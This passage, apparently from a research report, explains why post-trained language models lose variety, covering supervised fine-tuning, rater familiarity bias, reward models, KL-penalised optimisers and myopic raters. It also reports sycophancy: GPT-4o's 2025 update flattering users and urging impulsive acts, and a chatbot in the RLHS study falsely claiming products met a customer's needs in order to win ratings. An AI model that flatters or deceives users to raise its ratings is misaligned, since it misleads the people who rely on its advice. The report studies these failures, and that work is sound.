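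Other models also lose variety early. Zhang and colleagues, who attribute mode collapse to raters' familiarity bias, measured the variety of poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 at each stage of training. It was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Preference training nearly halved the remaining variety, but about 70% of the total fall came during supervised fine-tuning. In the two model families that Nik Khah and Bahreini studied, stories became more predictable to an unrelated model, and almost all of that increase also came during supervised fine-tuning.

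Supervised fine-tuning does not have to narrow a model. Instruct regained a median of 40% of the variety that Think's fine-tuning had removed. Skobelev and colleagues offer an explanation, which is that fine-tuning pulls a model towards the variety of its examples, whatever that is. They prove that

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

where $C(p)$ is the collision probability of the source of the examples and $C(q)$ is the model's. If the divergence is 0.01 and two answers from the source match 38% of the time, two answers from the model must match between 28% and 48% of the time.

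A model that has not yet come that close can vary too little or too much. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models began with median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough survey answers all four came close to 1. The starting ratios on human solutions to programming problems ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied too much, and fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. If a model is already repetitive at this stage, the developer should look at the examples. If they came from two teacher models that write alike, they will vary little, and so will a student model that learns them well.

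### Responses that raters never saw

Early narrowing also affects the later stages, because the fine-tuned model usually writes the responses that raters compare. If the model takes an unusual approach once in 100 answers, about 2% of random pairs will compare that approach with another. If it does so once in 10,000 answers, a dataset of 40,000 pairs will contain about eight such comparisons, spread over many prompts. The reward model would then learn very little about the unusual approach, even if raters strongly preferred it.

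*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team based mainly at Meta, showed that this happens with everyday requests. The team asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses that reflected different values. For example, one response to someone struggling with a loss might offer the support of faith, while another might offer a secular reminder that healing takes time. The team then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. Only 41% of people's preferences fell within the range of the models' English answers.

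They also checked what a rater would see in a set of four sampled answers, the most that developers usually show. Averaged over the models, such a set included an answer reflecting traditional values 15% of the time, and one stressing economic and physical security 30% of the time. Choosing words more randomly did not reliably increase the variety. The models could write the missing kinds of answer when asked for a range of values. A developer who saw only the final comparisons might wrongly conclude that nobody wanted those answers.

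Once unusual answers appear, the raters' original choices show whether people rejected them. But a model's rarest answers are often its worst. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes improbable words more frequent, gave less predictable stories in 19 of 20 pairs. It also produced a story in which a map shows a river and the next line says the river has not existed for centuries.

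The two researchers read eight pairs of stories, four from this method and four from ordinary sampling, without knowing which story was which. They gave a coherence score of 2 out of 5 or lower to three of the eight less predictable stories and one of the eight more predictable ones, and they preferred the more predictable story in six pairs. Eight pairs are too few to establish a rate, but they show how a rater who sensibly prefers coherent stories could look biased against novelty. To find out whether raters reject novelty itself, a developer needs unusual answers that are also coherent, and may have to get people to write them.

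### What a rater's bias would do

Suppose that unusual answers do reach the raters, that the answers are good, and that the raters have a slight familiarity bias. Zhang and colleagues derive what the optimiser would then do by putting their formula for the reward, with its bonus $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for typical text, into the exact solution of the standard objective:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

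The noise term $\epsilon(x)$ again cancels out. The exponential of $(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the power $\alpha/\beta$, which combines with the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in front:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The last factor is constant among equally useful responses, so the trained model's distribution over them is proportional to the reference distribution raised to the power $\gamma$. Any $\gamma$ above 1 shifts probability from unlikely responses to likely ones.

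Suppose the reference model gives three equally good answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. With the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 for $\alpha$, $\gamma$ is 6.7. This mild bias would cause a severe collapse, with the trained model giving the first answer 97% of the time, the second 3% and the third 0.2%.

But this calculation mixes units, because it puts the per-token estimate into a formula for whole responses, as the appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper confirms. For 100-token answers, the converted weight is 0.0057 and $\gamma$ falls to about 1.06.

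| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| $\gamma=6.7$ (mixed units) | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.93 |
| $\gamma=1.06$ (100-token answers) | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

With consistent units, the bias hardly changes the three probabilities. The correction is smaller for short answers and zero for single-token answers, such as the name of a US state. However, an estimate from HelpSteer's full-length responses may not apply to one-word answers. If the answers differ in length, each has its own exponent, and no single $\gamma$ describes the result.

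So the proof still shows that a positive $\alpha$ sharpens the distribution, but the measured $\alpha$ does not imply a collapse in a case like this one. However, the three answers in the example are exact wordings, which works in favour of Zhang and colleagues. Two 100-token texts with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 differ in log-probability by only 0.005 per token, whereas ordinary pairs of responses differ by about 0.5 per token, a hundred times as much. No exact wording of a long response is at all likely, and people who complain that a model lacks variety usually mean that it gives too few kinds of answer.

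Suppose the reference model writes conventional and unusual stories equally often, and a typical unusual story has a log-probability 0.5 lower per token. The two kinds can be equally common because there are many more ways to be unusual. As in the earlier HelpSteer calculation, the bias makes the reward for conventional stories 0.285 higher, and raters choose them 57% of the time. If $\beta$ is 1, the trained model also writes conventional stories about 57% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, their odds rise by a factor of $e^{2.85}$, or about 17, and they make up nearly 95% of the output.

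This rough calculation assumes that all stories of one kind are equally likely per token, but it shows that the correction does not rule out the raters as a cause of the lost variety. A small familiarity bias could narrow a model a great deal if the penalty for moving away from the reference model is weak, but hardly at all if the penalty is strong. The derivation also uses the same model as the reference and as the measure of typicality. In practice, the reference is usually the fine-tuned model, which may already be narrow, while the HelpSteer estimate used base models.

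Zhang and colleagues conclude that raters' bias toward familiar text "plays a central role in mode collapse". Their regression measures this preference in the labels and their proof gives the direction of its effect, but neither measures how much of the lost variety it causes. A researcher could test this by training two copies of one model, the first on the raters' labels and the second on the same labels corrected for familiarity. If the second copy kept much more variety, the raters' bias would have caused the difference.

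### How an optimiser turns a small majority into a large one

Optimisers can reduce the variety of a model's answers even when raters have no familiarity bias. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of this. Suppose 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. A perfect reward model gives the first a slightly higher score, and a language model that maximises the score without penalty will always give that answer. Xiao and colleagues call the near-total disappearance of a minority preference *preference collapse*.

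The usual penalty weakens this effect. With a 51% majority, the majority's choice gets a reward 0.04 higher than the other answer. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the majority's choice 51% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 60% when $\beta$ is 0.1, and 98% when $\beta$ is 0.01.

But the penalty also keeps the trained model's answers close to the reference model's. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 99% of the time and answer B 1%, while 70% of raters prefer B. With $\beta$ at 1 and a perfect reward model, the trained model still gives A about 98% of the time. Anyone judging raters' preferences from its output would wrongly conclude that they overwhelmingly prefer A.

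In experiments on two small models, Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model usually gave one of two random responses nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that differences in length may cause this imbalance. These are again probabilities of exact wordings, so they are weak evidence of how often a model gives each kind of answer.

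Later work attributes more of the lost variety to the objective itself. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that with a weak penalty, or with equal rewards for all correct answers, the optimal solution tends to concentrate on few answers. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence, a common suggestion for preserving variety, does not by itself prevent this. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward can lead to collapse even when several outcomes are about equally good. On that view, too little exploration and too weak a penalty do not fully explain the loss.

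These results describe ideal solutions or idealised training, and real training usually stops well short of that ideal. The last stage of Olmo's training had no KL penalty, so in theory the model should have ended up with only the highest-scoring answers. Instead, Think regained a little variety in that stage and Instruct lost a little on average, although on school mathematics problems the stage removed 37% of the base model's variety from Instruct. A developer therefore has to measure how far its own optimiser has gone, which it can do by keeping the reward model fixed, repeating the training with several values of $\beta$, and counting how often each kind of answer appears.

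### The writer and the judge

A reward model can also cause the loss by underestimating how often raters choose unusual answers. Raters might choose a certain kind of unusual answer in half of the comparisons that include it, while the reward model predicts 30% because it was trained on few examples and learned to associate unusual wording with mistakes. Its average accuracy could still look fine if such answers are rare in the test data. To detect the error, the developer needs new human comparisons with many unusual answers, and should check the model's predictions for those answers separately against the raters' choices.

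This check is needed because the language model's writing may not show what the reward model prefers. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that writing and preferences can differ. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training. Each checkpoint wrote stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. As measured by an unrelated base model, the trained models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the base model's in one family, and 24% to 25% less in the other.

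The models' judgements changed much less. No trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point when the judge was asked which story was better. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only ten prompts, and the true growth could be up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 on the most different pairs. The HelpSteer estimate implies that people would choose the more predictable of two such stories 4 to 6 points more often than chance. Each pair also compared stories from different training stages, so the researchers could not tell whether a judge preferred predictable writing or the output of a particular stage.

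A language model answering a question about two stories is not a reward model trained on raters' choices, and larger models may behave differently. Still, if a model can start writing more predictably without also coming to favour predictable writing when it judges stories, its writing is poor evidence of what its raters prefer or what its reward model scores highly.

### Lighthouse keepers

One well-documented case shows how hard it is to identify the cause of lost variety afterwards. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from different developers for 20,000 stories, using bare requests such as "Write a story." At least one of just 11 words, including Elias, Mara, keeper and lighthouse, appeared in 88% of the stories. About half of the stories contained a lighthouse.

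They then searched the training data of Olmo 3, one of the four models. "Elias" appeared about 2,400 times per million words in the generated stories, 53 times in the fiction used for post-training, and fewer than three times in contemporary novels. Only about 4% of the 79,000 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data.

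These figures show that the model did not copy what was common in its data. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred response in each pair, so the rising share does not establish that the labellers preferred lighthouse stories. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected responses, the labels did not favour them, and the models that wrote the responses already used them often. The data are public, so this would be easy to check. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, but they leave testing this to later work.

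Banning the overused words would not solve the problem. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave models a list of forbidden names, the models began repeating other names instead. Causes can combine, as when raters have a slight bias and the penalty is weak, so a developer should run all four of the checks below, even if an early one finds a problem.

| Cause | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Raters never saw unusual answers | Variety was already low before preference training, and the logged comparisons contain few unusual answers | Count the kinds of answer among the candidates, then add good unusual answers by hand and see whether raters choose them |
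| Raters rejected them | Unusual answers appear in the comparisons and lose, even when they are as correct and clear as the alternatives | Run blind comparisons of conventional and unusual answers of equal quality |
| The reward model misjudged them | Raters choose unusual answers more often than the reward model predicts | Collect fresh human comparisons and compare predicted with actual choices for unusual answers alone |
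| The optimiser amplified a small majority | The reward model matches the raters, but the trained model gives the favoured answer far more often than raters chose it | Keep the reward model fixed and repeat the training with several values of $\beta$, or give equally good answers equal scores and see whether variety still falls |

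## Modelling the rater as a short-sighted agent

A developer who finds that raters passed over good unusual answers they could have tried still needs to know why. One possible reason is that the raters were myopic, as the theory of incentivised exploration assumes. Among the people whose judgements train AI models, a user who decides which model to rely on is quite close to the theory's agents, but an annotator who has to compare two given responses is not.

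### The standard model

Slivkins sets out the problem as a protocol that repeats every round:

1. The principal sends a message to a newly arrived agent, such as a recommendation or a list of past results.
2. The agent chooses an arm.
3. The agent receives that arm's reward.
4. The principal sees the choice and the reward.

Nobody sees what the other arm would have given. Each agent acts once, knows how likely each arm is to have any given value, and picks

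$$a_t=\arg\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[\mu_a\mid I_t]$$

where $\mu_a$ is the average reward of arm $a$ and $I_t$ is everything agent $t$ knows. The agent is myopic because the formula gives no credit for what later agents would learn from the choice. In the simplest version the message contains every past choice and reward.

Suppose the value of a familiar option is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, and the value of a novel option anywhere between 0 and 1. One trial reveals an option's value exactly. The familiar option is worth 0.6 on average and the novel one 0.5, so the first agent takes the familiar option and everyone learns its value, $f$. If $f$ is below 0.5, the second agent tries the novel option, and every later agent knows both values and picks the better one. If $f$ is above 0.5, which happens three times in four, all later agents stick with the familiar option.

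A novel option beats a familiar one worth $f$ with probability $1-f$. The chance that the novel option is better and nobody ever tries it is therefore

$$\int_{0.5}^{0.8}\frac{1-f}{0.4}\,df=0.2625$$

or about 26%. When this happens, each agent loses 0.19 on average. Averaged over all cases, a thousand agents would have a total regret of about 49. If the second agent always tried the novel option, the expected total would be 0.27, however many agents came afterwards.

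The second agent still has no reason to do it. If $f$ is 0.65, trying the novel option costs that agent 0.15 on average. Each later agent gains $(1-f)^2/2$ on average, or 0.061, because they can switch if the novel option turns out better and ignore it otherwise. The trial is worth it for the group if the number of later agents, $n$, satisfies

$$n>\frac{2(f-0.5)}{(1-f)^2}$$

which means at least three later agents when $f$ is 0.65 and more than 15 when $f$ is 0.8. A developer with millions of users would easily pass either threshold. A company that is adapting a model for a dozen employees might not, and then leaving the novel option alone could be the right decision.

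### When results are noisy

A single trial rarely shows how good a kind of response is. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved that the trap also exists when rewards are random. Their agents see all past results and estimate each arm's value, and the estimate can lie anywhere within a margin of uncertainty around the arm's average reward so far. The result therefore covers optimists, pessimists, and people who are hopeful about one arm and doubtful about the other. There is always some chance that all but a few agents choose the worse arm. That chance shrinks exponentially as the margin widens, but it doesn't vanish as more agents arrive, so expected regret keeps growing in proportion to their number.

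Pessimism about untried options doesn't help, but optimism does, even if few people have it. With a fraction $q$ of optimists, the regret over $T$ agents is at most of the order of

$$T\,e^{-c\,\eta}+\frac{\eta}{q}$$

where $\eta$ sets the width of the margin and $c$ is a positive constant. Making optimists ten times rarer multiplies only the second term by ten, and that term does not grow with the number of agents. So a few enthusiasts for the unusual could do most of the exploring for everyone else, provided they are optimistic enough to keep the first term small.

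Myopic choice can also work well without any help. Banihashem and colleagues cite earlier proofs that it does when agents' circumstances differ enough, because an option that looks poor to most people will look best to some. It can also do well when a very large number of options are nearly as good as the best. Chatbots seem to meet both conditions, since users bring very different requests and a request for a story has many good answers. But the proofs about differing circumstances need strong assumptions, such as rewards that depend linearly on a few known features. And having many nearly optimal answers doesn't help find a rare kind of answer that is much better than the rest.

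### Three kinds of short-sightedness

Calling a rater short-sighted can mean that the rater prefers the familiar, doesn't care what others would learn, or judges too early. The running example shows why familiarity bias and myopia need to be treated separately.

Suppose agents have a familiarity bias, so their enjoyment of the familiar option exceeds its true value by 0.05. The second agent then tries the novel option only if $f$ is below 0.45, and the chance that a better novel option stays untried rises from 26% to 33%. The bias also affects choices after a trial. If the trial shows that the novel option is better by 0.03, agents still pick the familiar one, whereas myopic agents without the bias would switch immediately. Showing people good evidence about the novel option therefore removes the effects of myopia but not those of the familiarity bias.

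A rater can be free of both and still judge a response before its consequences show. The best-known possible example is OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update, released on 25 April, flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably helped to weaken the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

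The company called this an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't show that users judged too early, because some people may have a taste for agreement that remains even after they have seen where it leads.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated the two possibilities by measuring what happened afterwards. They argue that someone who rates a conversation as soon as it ends is partly predicting how things will turn out, and that the model can influence this prediction. They mainly tested this in a simulated shop, where a chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer and supplied 10,000 training comparisons. When they trained the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, the ratings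 rose while the purchases got worse. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did.

Their alternative, hindsight feedback, collects a rating after simulating the customer's decision and its result. They had 200 people each shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. After deciding whether to buy, each person rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

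| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same first ratings, although one gave much worse advice. These results come from real people, but the training labels came from a simulated customer. A wrong claim about a product is also unusually easy to expose, and simulating the consequences of career advice would be much harder.

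Neither OpenAI nor Liang and colleagues examined novelty. Raters who judge early could mark down an unusual answer that takes effort to follow but proves useful later, such as an unfamiliar way of organising a program, or favour one that looks clever but doesn't work. Hindsight can improve judgements only of responses that somebody has tried.

### Who chooses what gets tried

An ordinary annotator does not decide which responses get tried. The sampler has drawn both responses before she sees them, and the developer will learn something about each whichever one she prefers. Avoiding the unusual one saves her no trouble, and the result of her choice doesn't affect her. Her familiarity bias and early judgements can still distort the labels, but myopia in the theory's sense hardly applies.

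Her choices do affect what later raters see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a platform that draws a few samples from its current model, lets users pick one, and trains the next model on their picks. Suppose that 10% of responses are unusual, that users see two at a time, and that when a pair contains one of each kind, they pick the conventional one 57% of the time. If each new model exactly reproduces the picks, the unusual share falls to 8.7% after one round and to 2.4% after ten. If half the training data instead comes from a fixed reference set in which 10% of the examples are unusual, the share levels off at about 9%. The decline results from users' slight preference for conventional responses, not from any refusal to explore, and the platform could limit it by changing the mix of training data.

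The myopic model fits better when people must choose before they know what they will get. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026), users choose between competing AI platforms based partly on quality and partly on fixed attachments, so they often default to the one they know. Each platform learns only from the users who choose it, so the developer of a new model gets no feedback from people who don't try it, much as nobody learns the value of the novel option in the running example.

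Users who read two answers and then rely on one are somewhere in between, and how much they learn about each answer depends on the task. Reading a poem is experiencing it, so comparing two poems counts as trying both. But a recipe or a piece of code can be judged only by using it, and someone who cooks the conventional recipe doesn't learn how the other one tastes.

In some annotation set-ups, the rater chats with a model, chooses one of two replies at each turn and continues the conversation from the one she chose. After five turns she has followed one of 32 possible conversations. If she picked the conventional plan for a story on the first turn, neither she nor the developer finds out how the unusual plan would have developed. Her choice is therefore a decision about exploration, even though she saw both plans. She may explore a little for her own benefit because she has several turns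 left.

Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, asked whether such short bursts add up to enough exploration. They mention people who prompt an AI several times for a CV or an image and keep the best result. If one trial reveals everything about an option, as in the running example, they do add up to enough, because the first user who can make two attempts and keep the better result tries both options. But if results are random, a good option can have an unlucky run early on, after which no user with only a few attempts expects to gain from trying it, so nobody does. The paper proves that a good option is abandoned in this way with positive probability for any fixed number of attempts, whether users care about their best result, their worst or the total.

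The proof assumes that every user sees the results of all earlier users and that each attempt has a small cost. Chatbot users mostly see their own results and what they learn from friends and social media. Banihashem and colleagues leave open what happens when people see only part of the history.

Some users also make choices to influence what the system learns about them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who can steer an algorithm by refusing tempting content. If that content holds their attention twice as long as what they really value, they have to refuse it more than half the time before an algorithm that maximises engagement will offer the other kind instead. Refusing means enjoying less now, so only users who look far enough ahead will do it. In the model, giving users a way to signal disinterest that takes a little effort,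 such as an extra click, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to look. The paper also cites experiments in which real users adapted their behaviour to influence later recommendations. Such people consider their own future, but may still ignore what their choices would teach the system about everyone else.

### Raters who are still learning what they like

In the standard protocol, the principal sees the reward, but a developer usually sees only which response someone picked, not how much it helped them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this harder case. In each round, a person asks for an arm, and an assistant sees the request and pulls either that arm or a different one. Only the person sees the resulting reward.

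If the person already knows what they like and only occasionally chooses wrongly, the assistant can keep pulling whichever arm the person has asked for most often. It will make only a limited number of mistakes on average, however long the process runs. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores makes a similar assumption, that each choice is a noisy reading of a fixed preference.

The same strategy can fail permanently if the person is still learning. Suppose the familiar option in the running example is worth 0.7. The person asks for it every time, and the assistant supplies it. Each request looks like further evidence that the person prefers this option, though they have never tried the alternative. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of lock-in can happen with positive probability.

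They also prove that a simple change prevents this. The assistant keeps pulling each arm occasionally, though less and less often, and otherwise pulls the arm the person has requested most often. As long as the person asks most often for the arm with the best average so far, the average loss per round falls to zero. The person doesn't need to be paid or persuaded to explore, because the assistant does the exploring.

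The researchers then trained assistants for simulated people who chose among four arms for 50 rounds. One kind of simulated person chose the arm that had done best so far 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise. An assistant that correctly modelled this learning rule raised the total reward by 2.1 successes, while one that assumed the person already knew the best arm lowered it by nearly 4. The wrong assumption did harm under four of the five learning rules tested.

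Another simulated person stayed with an arm after a success and switched after a failure. This is a poor rule on its own, because the person never settles on the best arm. But the person's next choice always shows the assistant whether the last trial succeeded. With the assistant's help, this person's regret over the 50 rounds was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided learner. A developer might learn more from users who readily abandon a disappointing answer than from loyal users with better judgement.

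In a variant of the task, the assistant decided each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person choose. It learned to try the arms evenly at first so the person could find out what they liked, then to watch the person's choices, and finally to act on what it had seen. When the simulated person already knew the best arm, it skipped the initial exploring. For preference training, this suggests letting people use several kinds of response before treating their choices as labels, though Chan and colleagues tested only simulated people.

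### How far people explore unprompted

Real people do explore, at least when they can use what they learn. In the Horizon Task, a common laboratory test, people choose between two options with unknown average payoffs. The first four choices are fixed in advance to control how much people know about each option, and participants then get either one free choice or six (*Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*). *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that people with one choice left cannot use what they learn from it, while people with six may benefit from exploring early. An annotator who judges one pair and moves on to an unrelated prompt is in the same position as a participant with one free choice.

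People explore partly by favouring options they are unsure about (directed exploration) and partly by choosing more randomly (random exploration). *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that uncertainty was the best predictor of exploratory choices in its task. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* describes evidence that people can randomise more when randomness is more useful. In the running example, if each agent took the worse-looking option just 2% of the time, it would take about 50 agents on average for one to try the novel option, and everyone would then know its value.

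Customers seem to explore outside the laboratory too. In *Exploration in the wild*, Schulz, Bhui and colleagues analysed 1.6 million orders by about 195,000 customers of a food delivery service. Customers were drawn to restaurants whose quality was uncertain, adjusted how much they explored to the average quality in their city, and used features of restaurants they knew to guess which new ones were promising. But among more than 280,000 supermarket shoppers, the longer someone had kept buying the same product, the less likely they were to try an alternative. Habits with an AI model might follow either pattern, and we can't tell from these datasets which is more likely.

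Diners and shoppers benefit from their own discoveries, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether people explore for others. In *Exploring new technologies for the future generation*, Nakawake and Kobayashi (2024) tested this question directly. Participants had 50 turns and could spend each either improving the design of a virtual arrowhead or hunting with it for points. Some worked alone. Others knew that a second person would inherit their final design, and some of these also received a bonus equal to their successor's score.

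A simple version of the researchers' model shows how much the bonus should matter to someone who cares only about their own payoff. Suppose that spending a fraction $t$ of the time on design makes hunting $1+2t$ times as productive. Without the bonus, the designer earns $(1-t)(1+2t)$, which is highest at $t = 1/4$. With the bonus, the designer earns $(2-t)(1+2t)$ if the successor spends all their time hunting, and the best $t$ rises to $3/4$.

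In the experiment, people who received the bonus explored more than those working alone, but having a successor without the bonus led to no detectable increase. A small increase could have gone undetected, so the result supports the assumption of myopia but doesn't show that people give no weight to those who come after them.

Studies of people learning side by side are less consistent. *Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) found behaviour consistent with free-riding on other people's experiments, but also "lonely pioneers" who kept exploring alone. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, a review by Morishita and Suzuki (2026), describes experiments in which people explored less in groups than alone, and another in which watching adventurous partners made people more adventurous. Morishita and Suzuki's own experiment found that people prefer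 to learn from partners who explore less. If AI users are similar, there may well be a few pioneers, but others may be slow to notice what they find.

No research paper posted since June 2025 reports a trial of incentivised exploration with raters of AI output, though a developer could have run one privately. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), researchers paid annotators about $15 an hour to rate 15 distinct responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts, and collected 25 ratings of each response. But the researchers chose what the annotators read, so the annotators had no choice about whether to explore. In a direct test, raters would have to choose between a familiar kind of answer and an untried one before seeing either, and a random half of them would have to be told that their choice would help decide what later users are offered.

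## Setting payments for exploration

Myopic agents avoid an untried option when it looks worse than the one they know, so an obvious remedy is to pay them the difference. This makes sense for people who choose what to try, such as a user deciding between a familiar model and a new one, or an annotator who picks her own tasks. Steele (2015), in *Incentives encourage greater exploration, research finds*, gives the example of crowdworkers who might spend all their time on familiar tasks with small but reliable rewards, and miss untried ones that would interest the researchers more.

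### Paying the gap

If the principal wants someone to try arm $i$, the smallest payment that works is

$$c=\max_j\hat\mu_j-\hat\mu_i$$

where $\hat\mu_j$ is the agent's current estimate of arm $j$'s average reward. This payment makes the agent indifferent between arm $i$ and the arm that looks best, and the theory assumes that an indifferent agent does what the principal wants.

In the running example, the first agent learns that the familiar option is worth $f$. The novel option is worth 0.5 on average. If $f$ is below 0.5, the second agent tries the novel option without payment. If $f$ is above 0.5, which happens three times in four, the developer has to pay $f-0.5$. This payment averages 0.15 when it is needed, or 0.1125 over all cases. The trial benefits each later agent by about 0.049 over all cases, so the total benefit exceeds the expected payment once there are at least three later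 agents.

A developer who has seen $f$ can be more selective. With ten later agents, a trial is worth buying if $f$ is below about 0.77, which means paying up to 0.27. If $f$ is higher, the novel option is too unlikely to be better.

This calculation treats the payment as a transfer. The second agent gives up 0.15 in reward, gets 0.15 in money and ends up no worse off. Much of the theory uses a stricter measure, total reward minus payments, which doesn't count the money as a benefit to the agent. The same trial lowers this total by 0.30 on average when a payment is needed, and it takes five later agents to make up the loss.

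The price also depends on when the developer pays. Before anyone has tried either option, the gap is only 0.1, because the familiar option is worth 0.6 on average. If the developer pays the first agent 0.1 to try the novel option, the second agent will try the familiar one without being paid, unless the novel option turned out to be worth more than 0.6. The chance that the better option stays untried is then 5%, compared with 26% when nobody pays. Waiting to learn what the familiar option is worth before paying would eliminate this risk, but the expected payment would be slightly higher.

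If agents also have a familiarity bias, the developer has to pay more. With the bias of 0.05 from the earlier calculation, the payment becomes $f-0.45$ whenever $f$ is above 0.45, and its expected cost over all cases rises from 0.1125 to 0.153.

### What a budget can buy

Frazier, Kempe and colleagues (2014), in *Incentivizing exploration*, worked out how much a principal can achieve with a limited budget, whatever the arms are like. In their model, everyone sees the full history, and each agent picks the arm with the highest expected reward plus payment. The principal discounts a reward $t$ rounds from now to $\gamma^t$ of its value. One can also think of $\gamma$ as the chance that the process continues for another round, so when $\gamma$ is 0.99, the process lasts 100 rounds on average.

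Let OPT be the expected discounted reward if the principal could choose every arm directly. A reward share $\rho$ and a payment share $b$ are *achievable* together if, for every possible set of arms, the principal can secure a reward of at least $\rho\cdot\text{OPT}$ while paying at most $b\cdot\text{OPT}$ in expectation. Frazier and colleagues proved that this is possible when

$$\sqrt{b}+\sqrt{1-\rho}>\sqrt{\gamma}$$

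and impossible when the left side is smaller than the right. For payment shares below $\gamma$, the principal can therefore guarantee any reward share below $1-(\sqrt{\gamma}-\sqrt{b})^2$. The table gives this limit for two discount factors.

| Payments as a share of OPT | Reward share when $\gamma=0.9$ | Reward share when $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 47% | 40% |
| 10% | 60% | 54% |
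| 25% | 80% | 75% |
| 50% | 94% | 92% |

Additional spending raises the guarantee most when the budget is small. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, spending 5% of OPT raises the guarantee from 1% to 40%, while increasing spending from 25% to 50% of OPT adds only 17 percentage points.

To prove that these shares are achievable, Frazier and colleagues used *time-expanded policies*. In each round, the principal offers the agent no payment with probability $p$. Otherwise she pays the agent to pull the arm that an optimal policy would choose next. She identifies that arm using only what the paid rounds have revealed, which makes the policy easier to analyse.

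Han, Kempe and Qiang (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money*, set out the main step in a more general form. Suppose that the arm that looks best has expected reward $x$, the target arm has expected reward $y$, and a unit of payment costs the principal as much as $\lambda$ units of reward. If every agent values money and reward equally, the principal's expected net gain in a round is

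$$p\,x+(1-p)\big(y-\lambda(x-y)\big)=y+(x-y)\big(p-\lambda(1-p)\big)$$

When $p=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the last term is zero and the round is worth exactly $y$, as if the principal had pulled the target arm herself at no cost. The extra reward from the rounds without payment covers the payments made in the others.

The drawback is that the optimal policy advances in only a fraction $1-p$ of the rounds, so the principal finds good arms later. The proof shows that this delay reduces the reward by at most a fraction $p\gamma$ of OPT. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, then $p$ is one third, and with $\gamma$ at 0.99 the principal is guaranteed at least 67% of OPT after subtracting the cost of payments.

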